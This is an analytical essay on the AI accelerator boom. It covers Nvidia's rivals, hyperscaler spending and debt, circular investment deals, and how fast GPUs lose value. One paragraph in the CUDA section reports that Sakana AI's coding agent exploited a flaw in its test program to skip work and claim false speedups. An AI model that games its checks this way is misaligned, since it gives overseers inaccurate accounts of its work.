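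Even a modest saving can justify a very large buyer designing its own chip. If the design costs $725 million, the high estimate for the newest manufacturing process, and the software costs as much again, the total is $1.45 billion. A chip that saves a quarter of what the buyer would have paid Nvidia recovers that sum once it has replaced $5.8 billion of Nvidia purchases. A hyperscaler can spend that much in weeks, but designing a chip would make no sense for almost any other company.

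Until recently, outsiders could only rent TPUs in Google's cloud. Google now also installs them in customers' own data centers and supplies them through Oracle and a company called Crux AI. Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, reports more than 100 significant TPU customers. Google's cloud business had revenue of $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Google called sales of TPU systems a "meaningful contributor" to the growth of that business but gave no separate figure for TPUs. Anthropic, one of the biggest customers, agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of the chips and employs enough engineers to adapt its software to them.

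Amazon's chip business passed an annual run rate of $25 billion in July 2026 and was more than doubling each year, according to Chen (2026), in *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*. This figure includes other Amazon chips, such as general-purpose processors, so the share from Trainium, its AI accelerator, is unclear. Amazon has since decided to sell its AI chips outside its own data centers, which Chen (2026), in *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call*, links to manufacturing capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's and Google's accelerators. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says the company installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, or over 2 million a year, but he didn't say how many are Trainium.

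### Nvidia's share and margins

Nvidia has lost surprisingly little ground so far. Stratechery expected it to face its first real challenge in inference, which depends less on CUDA and on huge connected systems. Yet the news site The Information estimated in mid-2026 that Nvidia's share of inference chips had risen to 74%, 董 reports. Such estimates depend on how one counts the TPUs that Google keeps for its own use. Nvidia's gross margin has also been steady, at 73% in fiscal 2024, 75% in fiscal 2025 and 73% in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Serious competitive pressure would normally have forced price cuts by then. But these figures may be too old to reflect Google's and Amazon's sales to outside customers, which took off in 2026.

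SiliconANGLE argued in January 2026 that Google's TPUs had reached a ceiling and that Nvidia would beat them as Intel had beaten the RISC workstations, because Nvidia sells far more chips, learns faster from making them, and improves its systems every year. The comparison is good, but the forecast already looks wrong, at least for sales. The RISC companies mostly had to find outside buyers for their machines, while Google can fill its own data centers with TPUs even if no one else buys them.

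The current GPU shortage may make every Nvidia rival look stronger than it is. The chief executive of Cerebras told analysts that long waits and high prices for GPUs create an opening for his company. Customers who can't get Nvidia's chips will put up with rewriting some of their software. If GPUs became plentiful and cheap, a start-up would probably lose those customers well before Google, the largest customer for its own chips, stopped using them.

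### When the miners stopped buying

Nvidia has already been through two demand shocks, both connected with Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. Until 2022 people could earn its currency, ether, by mining, in which computers raced to solve numerical puzzles. GPUs were good at this, so miners bought large numbers of gaming cards. During 2018 the price of ether fell by about 90%, and shops were left with cards that miners no longer wanted. In September 2022 Ethereum stopped using mining, at about the same time as the pandemic boom in PC sales ended.

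| Quarter ended | Gaming revenue | Data-center revenue | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | $1.76 billion | $0.79 billion | $3.18 billion |
| January 2019 | $0.95 billion | $0.68 billion | $2.21 billion |
| April 2022 | $3.62 billion | $3.75 billion | $8.29 billion |
| October 2022 | $1.57 billion | $3.83 billion | $5.93 billion |

Nvidia seems to have underestimated its dependence on miners, or at least didn't tell investors about it. In early 2018 it reported $289 million of quarterly sales specifically for mining, but miners had bought many more cards through ordinary shops. In 2022 it paid a $5.5 million penalty for not disclosing how much mining had contributed to its gaming sales in fiscal 2018. Unsold stock and purchase commitments from the second slump cost it about $2 billion.

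Nvidia still made a profit in every quarter in the table. It had plenty of cash, and because TSMC made its chips, it had no factories of its own to sit idle. Most importantly, it had other customers for much the same technology. Gamers kept buying cards after 2018, and in 2022 data center revenue held up while gaming revenue fell by more than half. Thinking Machines had no comparable second market when its government backers reduced their support.

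Gaming revenue protects Nvidia less now than it once did. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, data centers brought in about 90% of Nvidia's revenue and gaming less than 8%, down from more than half ten years earlier. If AI companies cut their orders sharply, gaming sales could not make up the difference. Nvidia would probably survive because of its profits, but many of its suppliers and customers have much thinner margins.

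### Whether AI-written code weakens CUDA

AMD has offered a tool that converts much CUDA code automatically since 2016, but it did little to reduce Nvidia's dominance. Programmers still had to diagnose crashes in the converted code and make it run fast. Coding agents can help with both tasks, so they could weaken Nvidia's position more than earlier translation tools did.

Language models were poor at writing GPU kernels at first. In early 2025 the best models matched PyTorch's normal speed on fewer than 20% of the 250 tasks in KernelBench, a Stanford test. Around the same time, the Japanese company Sakana AI claimed that its agent had made some operations 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers soon found that one of the agent's kernels was slower than the original. The agent had found a flaw in the testing program that let it skip some of the work, and Sakana apologized.

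Models have improved enormously since then, so those scores don't show what agents can do in December 2026. The Next Web's account of agents that rebuilt CUDA-like software for another company's chip in about 10 hours is a better indication. Such a project would once have taken a team months. Green and colleagues' $37 solvers also suggest that a customer can now afford custom code for jobs that would never have justified an engineer's salary.

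Agents should lower the cost of the bottom layers of the software most, because they can test a kernel thousands of times against a known correct answer. They help less when an error appears only after three weeks of training on 10,000 chips, since each attempt to reproduce it is expensive. They also can't supply a faster network or more manufacturing capacity at TSMC. Nvidia's engineers use agents too, and every improvement they make to a CUDA library raises the standard that a rival's software has to meet. Models have also been trained on far more CUDA code than code for any start-up's chip.

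The market hasn't yet behaved as if switching chips were nearly free. In June 2026 Qualcomm was discussing paying $4 billion for Modular, a start-up whose software lets the same AI program run on different makers' chips. That price would make little sense if a customer could get the same result from a coding agent in a weekend. Agents may be reducing the work of switching fastest for companies such as Anthropic, which already had the engineers to use several kinds of chip and can check the agents' work. A bank with a few hundred GPUs saves less by switching, and it still has to trust code that none of its staff fully understands.

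## Who is paying for the accelerator boom

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on buildings, chips and other long-lived assets in 2026, most of it for AI. That is nearly three times their capital expenditure in 2024, according to figures in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). For years these companies could pay for data centers out of their profits from advertising, online shopping and software. In the third quarter of 2026, three of the four spent more than their operations brought in, and they are borrowing heavily to continue. AI customers pay for a growing part of the boom, but far from all of it.

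### Following a dollar

The Next Web reported that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar customers paid, and investors supplied the other $1.09.

Much of that money goes to cloud providers. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) lists skilled staff and computing as the largest costs of AI companies, several of which own no large data centers. Cloud providers charge these companies by the hour for each GPU or sign them to longer contracts with a minimum spend.

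The cloud provider has usually spent its own money before the customer's dollar arrives, and most of it went on machines. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter was for servers and networking equipment, and the rest was for data centers. At Microsoft, about three-quarters of capital expenditure went to short-lived assets such as CPUs and GPUs, according to Sterling (2026), in *Bubble or Boom?*

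Nvidia keeps an unusually large share of its revenue as profit. Xinhua reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, with about 93% from data centers. Net income was $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue. Memory makers are taking a growing share of what Nvidia doesn't keep. In August Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, described memory prices as "extreme", and Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71% or 72% in the current quarter. Kress has been interim chief executive since Jensen Huang resigned on November 12.

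Cloud providers pay for chips before customers pay to use them, and lenders cover the gap. Lenders take little risk when the borrower is Microsoft, but much more when it is a young company whose only large customer is an AI company that is losing money.

OpenAI's revenue therefore matters to many companies that never deal with OpenAI directly. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue times 12) was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Two months is a short time, and conflicting reports of OpenAI's revenue make the trend harder to judge. In September, many news outlets reported a figure of $70 billion. Sources later told Axios that this figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, so the two companies' published revenues are hard to compare.

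OpenAI's computing commitments are much larger than its revenue. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, or three and a half times OpenAI's annualized revenue a year later. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion in computing costs by 2030, which suggests that much of the $1.4 trillion was never binding.

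Anthropic said in April 2026 that its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. It listed its shares in November, so it can now raise money from the public as well as from private investors and suppliers, and it will have to publish its accounts every quarter.

### The hyperscalers run short of cash

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure. The table combines Fitzgerald's spending figures with the cash flows that Yicai reported for the third quarter of 2026. The four companies are often called hyperscalers because they run the largest data centers.

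| Company | Capital expenditure planned for 2026 | Capital expenditure, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $78.7 billion | –$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion | –$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion | –$2.1 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion | $210.2 billion | –$26.1 billion |

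Larger totals in the press usually include more companies. The $828 billion total in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) includes up to $88 billion for SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI.

Microsoft's cash flow was healthy partly because some suppliers of data center capacity delivered late, so it invested less than the roughly $50 billion it had planned for the quarter. Over the 12 months to September, the four companies together had free cash flow of $62 billion, down from $209 billion over the previous 12 months.

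None of the four is close to running out of money. Meta has over $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Alphabet made a $26.2 billion profit in the same quarter that its free cash flow was negative, because it pays for servers upfront but spreads their cost over six years in its accounts. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's capital expenditure was 121% of its operating cash flow, and that it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes.

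Some of the older businesses that fund the boom are also slowing. Alphabet's advertising revenue grew at its slowest pace in five quarters, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). Amazon's advertising revenue rose by 11%, the least since it began publishing the figure in 2022, and sales from its own online stores rose by 2%. The earlier date of Amazon's summer sale explains part of the weakness, though analysts had already allowed for that.

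The rating agency S&P expects six large companies (the four hyperscalers, Oracle and SpaceX) to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that S&P forecasts a $71 billion shortfall for Meta alone in 2027. S&P has also changed the outlook for Meta's credit rating to negative.

### What lenders charge

Debt issued for advanced computing passed $680 billion by October 2026, about five times the total for all of 2023, according to a Federal Reserve study described in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Such debt made up about 31% of the bonds that financially strong companies outside finance issued in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. There are also private loans, which are harder to count.

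In eight days around the start of November, Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet borrowed $50 billion plus €15 billion. On notes due in 2046, Microsoft pays 6.15%, Meta 7.35% and Oracle 8.65% (Moltzen, 2026, *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*). Some of the debt will far outlast the chips it pays for. Meta has sold bonds due in 2065 and Alphabet a 100-year note (Rijo, 2026, *AI's debt bill*).

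Lenders can also insure themselves against a default, and the insurance costs more when the borrower seems riskier. At the end of November, insuring $10 million of debt for five years cost a total of about $656,000 for Nvidia, about $1.5 million for Oracle, and about $4.8 million for CoreWeave, nearly half the amount insured. CoreWeave is the best-known neocloud, a newer kind of company that mainly rents out accelerators, often bought with borrowed money.

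Moltzen also warns about old bonds that companies will have to replace at today's higher rates, but he overstates this risk, at least for now. The $9.5 billion he lists as due in the first half of 2027 is less than the four hyperscalers invest in five days. New borrowing matters much more, because it has to grow if spending grows and cash flow doesn't.

High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lending funds hold the riskier debt, which mostly funds data center developers. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, developers, private lenders and electricity companies connected with the boom. Their losses in a bust would be much smaller than that because most of these borrowers would still repay something.

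### When the seller funds the buyer

In a circular deal, a chipmaker or cloud company invests in a customer, which then uses the money to buy the investor's products. Microsoft made an early deal of this kind. Carpinelli and colleagues note that it invested over $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023 in return for a claim on roughly 49% of OpenAI's future profits, while OpenAI ran its models on Microsoft's cloud, Azure.

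A deal from November 2025 shows how the money moves when there are three companies. Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Suppose that both invest the full amount and that Microsoft spends half of Anthropic's $30 billion on Nvidia's systems (the real share is not public):

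1. Nvidia and Microsoft pay Anthropic $15 billion and receive shares.
2. Anthropic pays Microsoft $30 billion over several years. Half comes from the two investors, and the other half has to come from customers or other investors.
3. Microsoft pays Nvidia $15 billion for hardware. At a gross margin of 72%, Nvidia keeps $10.8 billion after the direct cost of making it.
4. Nvidia has recovered its $10 billion and still owns the shares. Microsoft has $15 billion left for buildings, electricity and profit.

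The revenue is real, since the computers exist and Anthropic uses them, but Anthropic has in effect paid half its bill in shares. The deal resembles the stock discounts that Cerebras gives its big customers. Investors may take Nvidia's $15 billion sale as proof that Microsoft's customers want that much computing, even though Nvidia provided much of the money. If Anthropic's customers left, Nvidia would lose both the value of its Anthropic shares and its next order.

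This deal is too small to explain Nvidia's sales of $115.8 billion in one quarter, since even the full $15 billion is spread over several years. Other deals are larger. OpenAI's February 2026 funding round included up to $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia, both of which sell to OpenAI. Together, the two investments could amount to more than a year and a half of OpenAI's revenue at its current rate.

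Chipmakers also help customers borrow. Yicai reports that, according to the Federal Reserve study, GPU makers often guarantee the resale value of chips that customers pledge as loan collateral, and that they and the hyperscalers often buy shares in the same borrowers. Suppose a neocloud borrows to buy $100 million of GPUs, and the chipmaker promises the lender that they will sell for at least $40 million after three years. If they sell for only $10 million, the chipmaker owes the lender $30 million. Old GPUs are most likely to be that cheap when demand for new ones is also weak, so the chipmaker would have to pay just as its own sales fell. Such vendor financing was also common before the telecommunications crash of 2001.

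### Few buyers and firm promises

Very few companies decide how many accelerators the world buys. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 65% of the global cloud market, according to Carpinelli and colleagues, and Meta builds on a similar scale for its own use. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, two direct customers accounted for 39% of Nvidia's revenue, though direct customers include manufacturers that assemble servers for others.

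Much of the cloud providers' contracted business comes from an even smaller group of AI companies. Microsoft has a $677 billion backlog of services that customers have contracted for but not yet used. At the end of 2025 the backlog was $625 billion, and about 45% of it came from OpenAI.

Companies can change their capital expenditure plans. Microsoft lowered its plan for 2026 by $5 billion in October, and any of the others could cut next year's spending after one bad quarter. But contracts are binding, and Lichtenberg reports that seven companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) have made more than $3 trillion of commitments that don't appear in their accounts as debt. More than $1 trillion is for signed leases that have not started, mostly because the buildings aren't finished. The other $2 trillion consists of guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which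 the buyer pays a minimum whether or not it uses what it ordered.

Alphabet alone has $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of future leases and similar obligations, some of which run past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Its operations brought in about $42 billion of cash in the third quarter, and at that rate it would take more than six years to bring in the total.

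Meta owns only 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will rent the sites once they open. Under terms Meta announced in October 2025, its first lease on the Louisiana site lasts only four years. But if Meta leaves within the first 16 years and the site is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta may have to pay the owners the difference.

The $3 trillion total overstates what the companies could lose. It adds up payments over many years without discounting the later ones, and a company that pays rent normally gets a useful building for it. The companies will never have to pay out on some of the guarantees. Many suppliers would probably accept a delay in a bust, because a developer with one tenant gains little by suing that tenant. Still, the promises would make it hard for the hyperscalers to cut their costs as quickly as their customers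 could. If OpenAI failed to pay for its part of the backlog, Microsoft would still owe rent on the data centers it had leased to serve OpenAI.

### Whether demand justifies the spending

Cloud providers are selling nearly everything they can build. In the third quarter, revenue rose 39% at Amazon's cloud business, 48% at Azure and 103% at Google Cloud. Google Cloud's operating profit rose to $11.1 billion from $3.6 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Amazon expects its cloud revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and to reach $1 trillion a year within five to ten years.

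Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, also conclude that new AI data centers should repay their cost quickly. Their estimate assumes that data centers stay as busy as they are now and that GPU rental prices hold. Both conditions reflect a shortage that the new data centers are being built to end.

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, offer a simple test of whether AI investment pays. Each year, it should satisfy

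AI revenue ≥ CapEx/L + Opex + rK

CapEx is the money invested and L is the number of years the equipment lasts, so the first term is the yearly depreciation. Opex is the yearly cost of running the equipment, K is the capital tied up, and r is the yearly return that investors and lenders require.

Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft plan to invest up to $595 billion in 2026. If everything they buy lasts six years, and assuming round figures of 5% of the investment for annual running costs and 8% for the required return, the three companies need about $177 billion of additional revenue a year: $99 billion to recover the investment, $30 billion for running costs and $48 billion for the return. Their cloud businesses took in about $39 billion more in the third quarter than a year earlier, or $157 billion at an annual rate.

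The comparison is rough in both directions, because some of the $595 billion is for warehouses or Google's own search engine, and some of the new revenue comes from ordinary cloud services. New revenue also lags behind new investment. A year earlier, all four hyperscalers were investing about $114 billion a quarter. Under the same assumptions, that pace requires about $135 billion of new revenue a year, and cloud growth alone now exceeds that. Past investment therefore seems to be paying off, but it is too early to judge the much larger sums of 2026. If the four companies invest $1 trillion in 2027, as Fitzgerald thinks likely, they will need nearly $300 billion a year of revenue beyond what the 2026 investment requires. If the equipment lasts four years instead of six, the revenue required for 2026 rises from $177 billion to $226 billion.

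A more serious doubt concerns who pays the cloud providers. OpenAI spends $2.09 for every dollar it earns, so part of Microsoft's and Oracle's revenue is investors' money. The test above counts that money as demand, although it would disappear if investors stopped providing it. No public figures show how much of the growth in cloud revenue comes from AI companies that lose money.

Some of the hardware isn't earning anything yet. In internal emails from August, first reported by Business Insider and cited by Sterling, Amazon expected about $5 billion of Nvidia systems to arrive before it was ready to install them, with about $3 billion more each month. Amazon says that keeping equipment near its sites is routine. Morgan Stanley estimates that American data centers will be 32 gigawatts short of power through 2028. These delays are evidence against a glut of computing today, because they come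 from a lack of electricity rather than a lack of customers, but chips lose value while they are in storage.

Wang and Chen sort these arguments by type of company. They propose to measure how much each business depends on AI, compare its price with the cash it can plausibly earn, test whether the price is rising explosively, track publicity and share sales, and check whether its investment is profitable. One of the price tests is whether a share's price rises faster the higher it gets, which is unusual in normal markets. Even a clear positive result would not prove a bubble, because a young industry's profits can also grow explosively.

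Wang and Chen run none of these tests. Their verdict, "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics", is a judgment based on other people's evidence up to May 2026. They think the greatest danger is in highly valued AI start-ups, applications with thin profits and speculative data center projects, and they find more support for the big infrastructure companies because their revenue is real. Separating the layers is sensible, but the argument is weak on the point that matters most for hardware. Nvidia's revenue is mostly other companies' capital expenditure, so it isn't evidence that the spending was wise. Wang and Chen partly recognize this problem, since one hypothesis they leave for later research is that risk rises when each company's investment depends on the next one's.

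Central banks worry more about the financing than about the technology. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, Reuters reported. It expected the largest cloud companies to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026 and called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It also thought share prices looked stretched on some measures, even after recent falls, and depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect. In September and October the Federal Reserve asked 23 banks, funds and advisers about threats to the financial system, and 87% named AI, up from 50% in May.

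These warnings are about how far losses would spread, and neither central bank has predicted a bust. The evidence of demand holds only as long as AI companies can raise money, so OpenAI's next few quarters will be more informative than Nvidia's.

### Two falls in share prices

The boom has already survived one scare among investors. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that nearly matched OpenAI's best public model in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for R1's base model at only $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and the purchase of chips. Investors concluded that AI might need far fewer accelerators than they had thought. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company.

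Spending went up. Within two weeks Alphabet said it would invest about $75 billion in 2025, and Amazon about $100 billion. In February Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. In the third quarter of 2025 the four American hyperscalers invested over 80% more than in an average quarter of 2024. Their managers argued that cheaper AI would attract more users and increase total demand for computing. Revenue since then is consistent with this, but nobody knows how much the companies would have spent without DeepSeek. They also had plenty of cash in 2025, so they could keep spending despite investors' nervousness.

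Chinese AI stocks fell further in autumn 2026. By late October the STAR 50, an index of technology shares in Shanghai, was about 40% below its midyear peak. Sterling cites a Reuters estimate that this erased about $480 billion. The broader CSI 300 index lost 8.5% in October, its worst month in more than a decade. The first full quarter after the fall ends on December 31, so companies' accounts can't yet show whether Chinese spending has dropped.

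American shares fell at about the same time, and the spending was a more direct cause. Meta's shares fell 7% after it reported its first negative free cash flow and raised the low end of its investment plan. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% on October 29, a record for the company. The next day, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of a poor forecast from Intel. Amazon and Alphabet still told investors they would spend considerably more in 2027.

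## How fast accelerators lose their value

Whether AI data centers pay for themselves depends heavily on how long their chips keep earning money. A chip can wear out physically. It also has a useful life, the number of years over which its owner spreads its cost in the accounts. Separately, economic depreciation is the fall in what the chip can earn or sell for, usually because better chips have come out. A six-year-old chip may run perfectly, be fully depreciated in the accounts, and rent for a third of its original rental price.

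Companies choose the useful life over which they depreciate their chips. One that buys $100 billion of chips and spreads the cost evenly records $16.7 billion of depreciation a year over six years, or $33.3 billion a year over three. Although the cash spent is the same, choosing six years instead of three raises reported profit by $16.7 billion a year for the first three years and lowers it by the same amount in each of the next three.

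If a company bought $100 billion of chips every year, it would eventually record $100 billion of depreciation a year whether it assumed the chips last three years or six. Under the three-year assumption it would reach that level in the third year, when the six-year assumption would still give only $50 billion. The gap persists as long as investment keeps growing, and AI investment has grown very fast.

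### Burry's accusation and the replies

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) takes the following useful lives from company filings. The last row shows the useful life that critics prefer.

| Company | Useful life of servers | Yearly depreciation on $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Alphabet, CoreWeave | 6 years | $16.7 billion |
| Meta | 5.5 years | $18.2 billion |
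| Amazon (part of its equipment) | 5 years | $20 billion |
| Critics' estimate | 2 to 3 years | $33.3 to $50 billion |

According to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026), companies commonly used to depreciate servers over three or four years, and most of the large companies have lengthened that period more than once. In early 2025, Amazon cut the useful life of some equipment from six years to five, citing faster progress in AI, while Meta lengthened that of its servers to five and a half years. Amazon also took a charge of about $920 million on equipment it retired early.

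Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, attacked the longer depreciation periods in November 2025. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that the industry would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. AFP's *AI's $400 bn problem* (2025) reports that Burry thought two or three years was realistic, mainly because Nvidia was releasing much better chips so quickly. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told AFP that chips lose 85% to 90% of their market value within three to four years. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had made a similar point in March 2025, when he remarked that, with the new Blackwell chips on sale, there were few circumstances in which the previous generation, Hopper, was fine.

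Nvidia replied to the critics that a lifespan of four to six years matched how customers used its chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive. Defenders also say that as a chip bought to train the largest models ages, it can move to easier work, such as running finished models or serving as a backup.

Cooper isn't persuaded that the useful lives are unreasonable, because each company has to estimate how long it will use its own equipment. Suppose one company plans to sell a $40,000 chip for $20,000 after three years, and another plans to run the same chip for six years until it is worthless. Both should record $6,667 a year in depreciation. "Fraud" also seems the wrong word for an estimate that companies publish and any investor can recalculate. But Rajgopal (2026) fairly objects in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*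 that an old chip still working doesn't prove that the companies' accounting is right or that buying the chip was a good investment.

### Few chips wear out in three years

The best-known figure for physical wear is a failure rate of 9% a year. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, traces it to Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, which are Hopper-generation chips. In 54 days, faulty GPUs stopped the training 148 times and faulty memory stopped it 72 times, or about nine stoppages a year for every 100 chips. But many of the chips behind such stoppages can be used again immediately. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from these failures, cites a study in which restarting the same hardware was enough 73% of the time, though at ByteDance it was enough only 23% of the time.

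Replacements are better evidence of wear than stoppages. Zeoli reports that Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois, needed only six of its 1,056 chips replaced, or 0.36% a year for the older A100 and 0.82% for the H100. Those rates are based on about four replaced A100s and two replaced H100s, and Delta's chips aren't used very heavily. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, found average utilization of 51% for its A100s and 20% for its H100s, which were then new. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM saw higher hardware failure rates in its AI clusters, at 2% to 5% a month, and the manufacturer had to repair much of the equipment. That figure probably includes many parts besides GPUs.

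Even if 9% of chips failed every year, about three-quarters would still be running after three years, so wear can't justify Burry's estimate of a two- to three-year useful life. Wear does add to costs, however. Cui and colleagues estimate that large systems would need 5% to 20% spare capacity to cover GPU failures.

### What old chips earn

Burry made his accusation when rental prices seemed to support it. H100 rents had fallen for two years, and the price of a one-year contract reached its low in October 2025. The table combines prices from Zeoli, a launch price from Latent Space, a September figure from 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, and October figures from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

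| Date | H100 rent per hour | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 2023 | about $4.70 | Early rental rate |
| Summer 2023 | over $8 | Peak of the first shortage |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Short-term |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Short-term |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| September 7, 2026 | $3.28 | Short-term |
| September 14, 2026 | $2.75 | Short-term, another index |
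| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Actual transactions |
| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Advertised |

Customers who commit for a year usually pay less per hour, so the table exaggerates both the fall in 2025 and the recovery. But contract prices alone rose 38% in five months. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that rentals without a contract had sold out for every type of GPU. By September, companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newest chips were renting H100s instead.

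Amazon rented out the A100 for $4.10 an hour in 2020, and in September 2026 it rented for between $1.02 and $1.58. That is a fall of 15% to 21% a year, close to the 19% a year for Symbolics' Lisp machines. The true fall may be smaller, because Amazon's list prices tend to be higher than those of smaller providers. An A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to run, so it still makes money. CoreWeave has signed A100 contracts that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Alphabet's head of infrastructure said in October 2025 that its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully in use.

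Resale prices are less informative. Laurent (2026), in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, found new 40-gigabyte A100s listed at $10,000 to $12,000 and refurbished ones at about $7,800, while a Reddit commenter said used ones sold for $2,000 to $4,000. These are mostly asking prices, and Laurent warns that they don't establish a general discount.

Rents are a better test of whether book values are too high. Zeoli takes an H100 that cost $40,000 in 2023, including its share of the server and network, and assumes that customers rent it 70% of the time. After the cost of power and space, it brings in $32,500 in the first year, $17,800 in the second and $14,700 in the third. If it is depreciated over six years, its book value after those three years is $20,000. That is not too high if rents stay at $2.35 an hour, because the H100 will bring in another $36,000 over the next three years. At the October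 2025 rent of $1.70, it would bring in $24,000.

The chip's remaining income would fall below $20,000 if the rent stayed under about $1.49. American accounting rules require a write-down when the cash that equipment is expected to generate falls below its value in the accounts, although companies normally test whole groups of assets together. Burry's complaint would be right for this chip only if rents fell by nearly half from October's $2.74 and stayed there. Luria's estimate also looks far too pessimistic, because it would value the three-year-old H100 at $4,000 to $6,000, which a buyer could earn back in four to six months.

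This buyer was lucky to have the chip in 2023, though. On the same assumptions, an owner who paid $40,000 but could charge only $1.70 from the start would need five years to recover the money, excluding interest.

Zeoli objects to spreading the cost evenly over the six years. The chip earns half of its six-year income in the first two years, but the company records only a third of its cost as an expense in that time. A company that keeps adding chips therefore looks unusually profitable. In Zeoli's model, depreciation equals 31% of a fleet's cash income while the fleet grows by 50% a year, and 40% once growth stops. Profit margins would therefore drop in a slowdown even if rents held up and no chip failed. Burry is right that the accounts overstate profits during the boom, but six years is a much better guess than three for how long the chips will earn money.

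### Electricity and idle chips

Electricity is a small part of an old chip's running cost, about $0.05 of the A100's $0.40 an hour. The larger cost may be the income lost by not using that power for a newer chip. The table shows September 2026 rents divided by each chip's maximum power, excluding the power used by cooling and the rest of the server.

| Chip | Rent per hour | Maximum power | Rent per kilowatt-hour |
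|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $1.02–1.58 | 400 watts | $2.55–3.95 |
| H100 | $3.28 | 700 watts | $4.69 |
| H200 | $4.56 | 700 watts | $6.51 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | $6.75 | 1,000 watts | $6.75 |

A data center that can't get more power could roughly double its rental income by replacing A100s with B200s, if it could get the B200s and cool them. Many older buildings can't supply the power and cooling that the newest racks need, which helps keep old chips in service for now. But the power shortage also gives owners a reason to retire them once new chips are plentiful.

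The newest chips' advantage depends on the work. SemiAnalysis says that Blackwell chips now produce up to 30 times as many tokens per second on the most demanding models as Hopper chips did a year earlier, partly because of better software. The gap must be narrower for some other work, because customers still pay half the price of a B200 for an H100. Older chips can be used to run smaller, openly available models. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from Ornn, which sells data on GPU prices, estimates that such models can run on rented GPUs for $0.12 to $0.35 per million tokens of output if the chips are always busy. Few customers keep chips that busy, so most would pay more per token.

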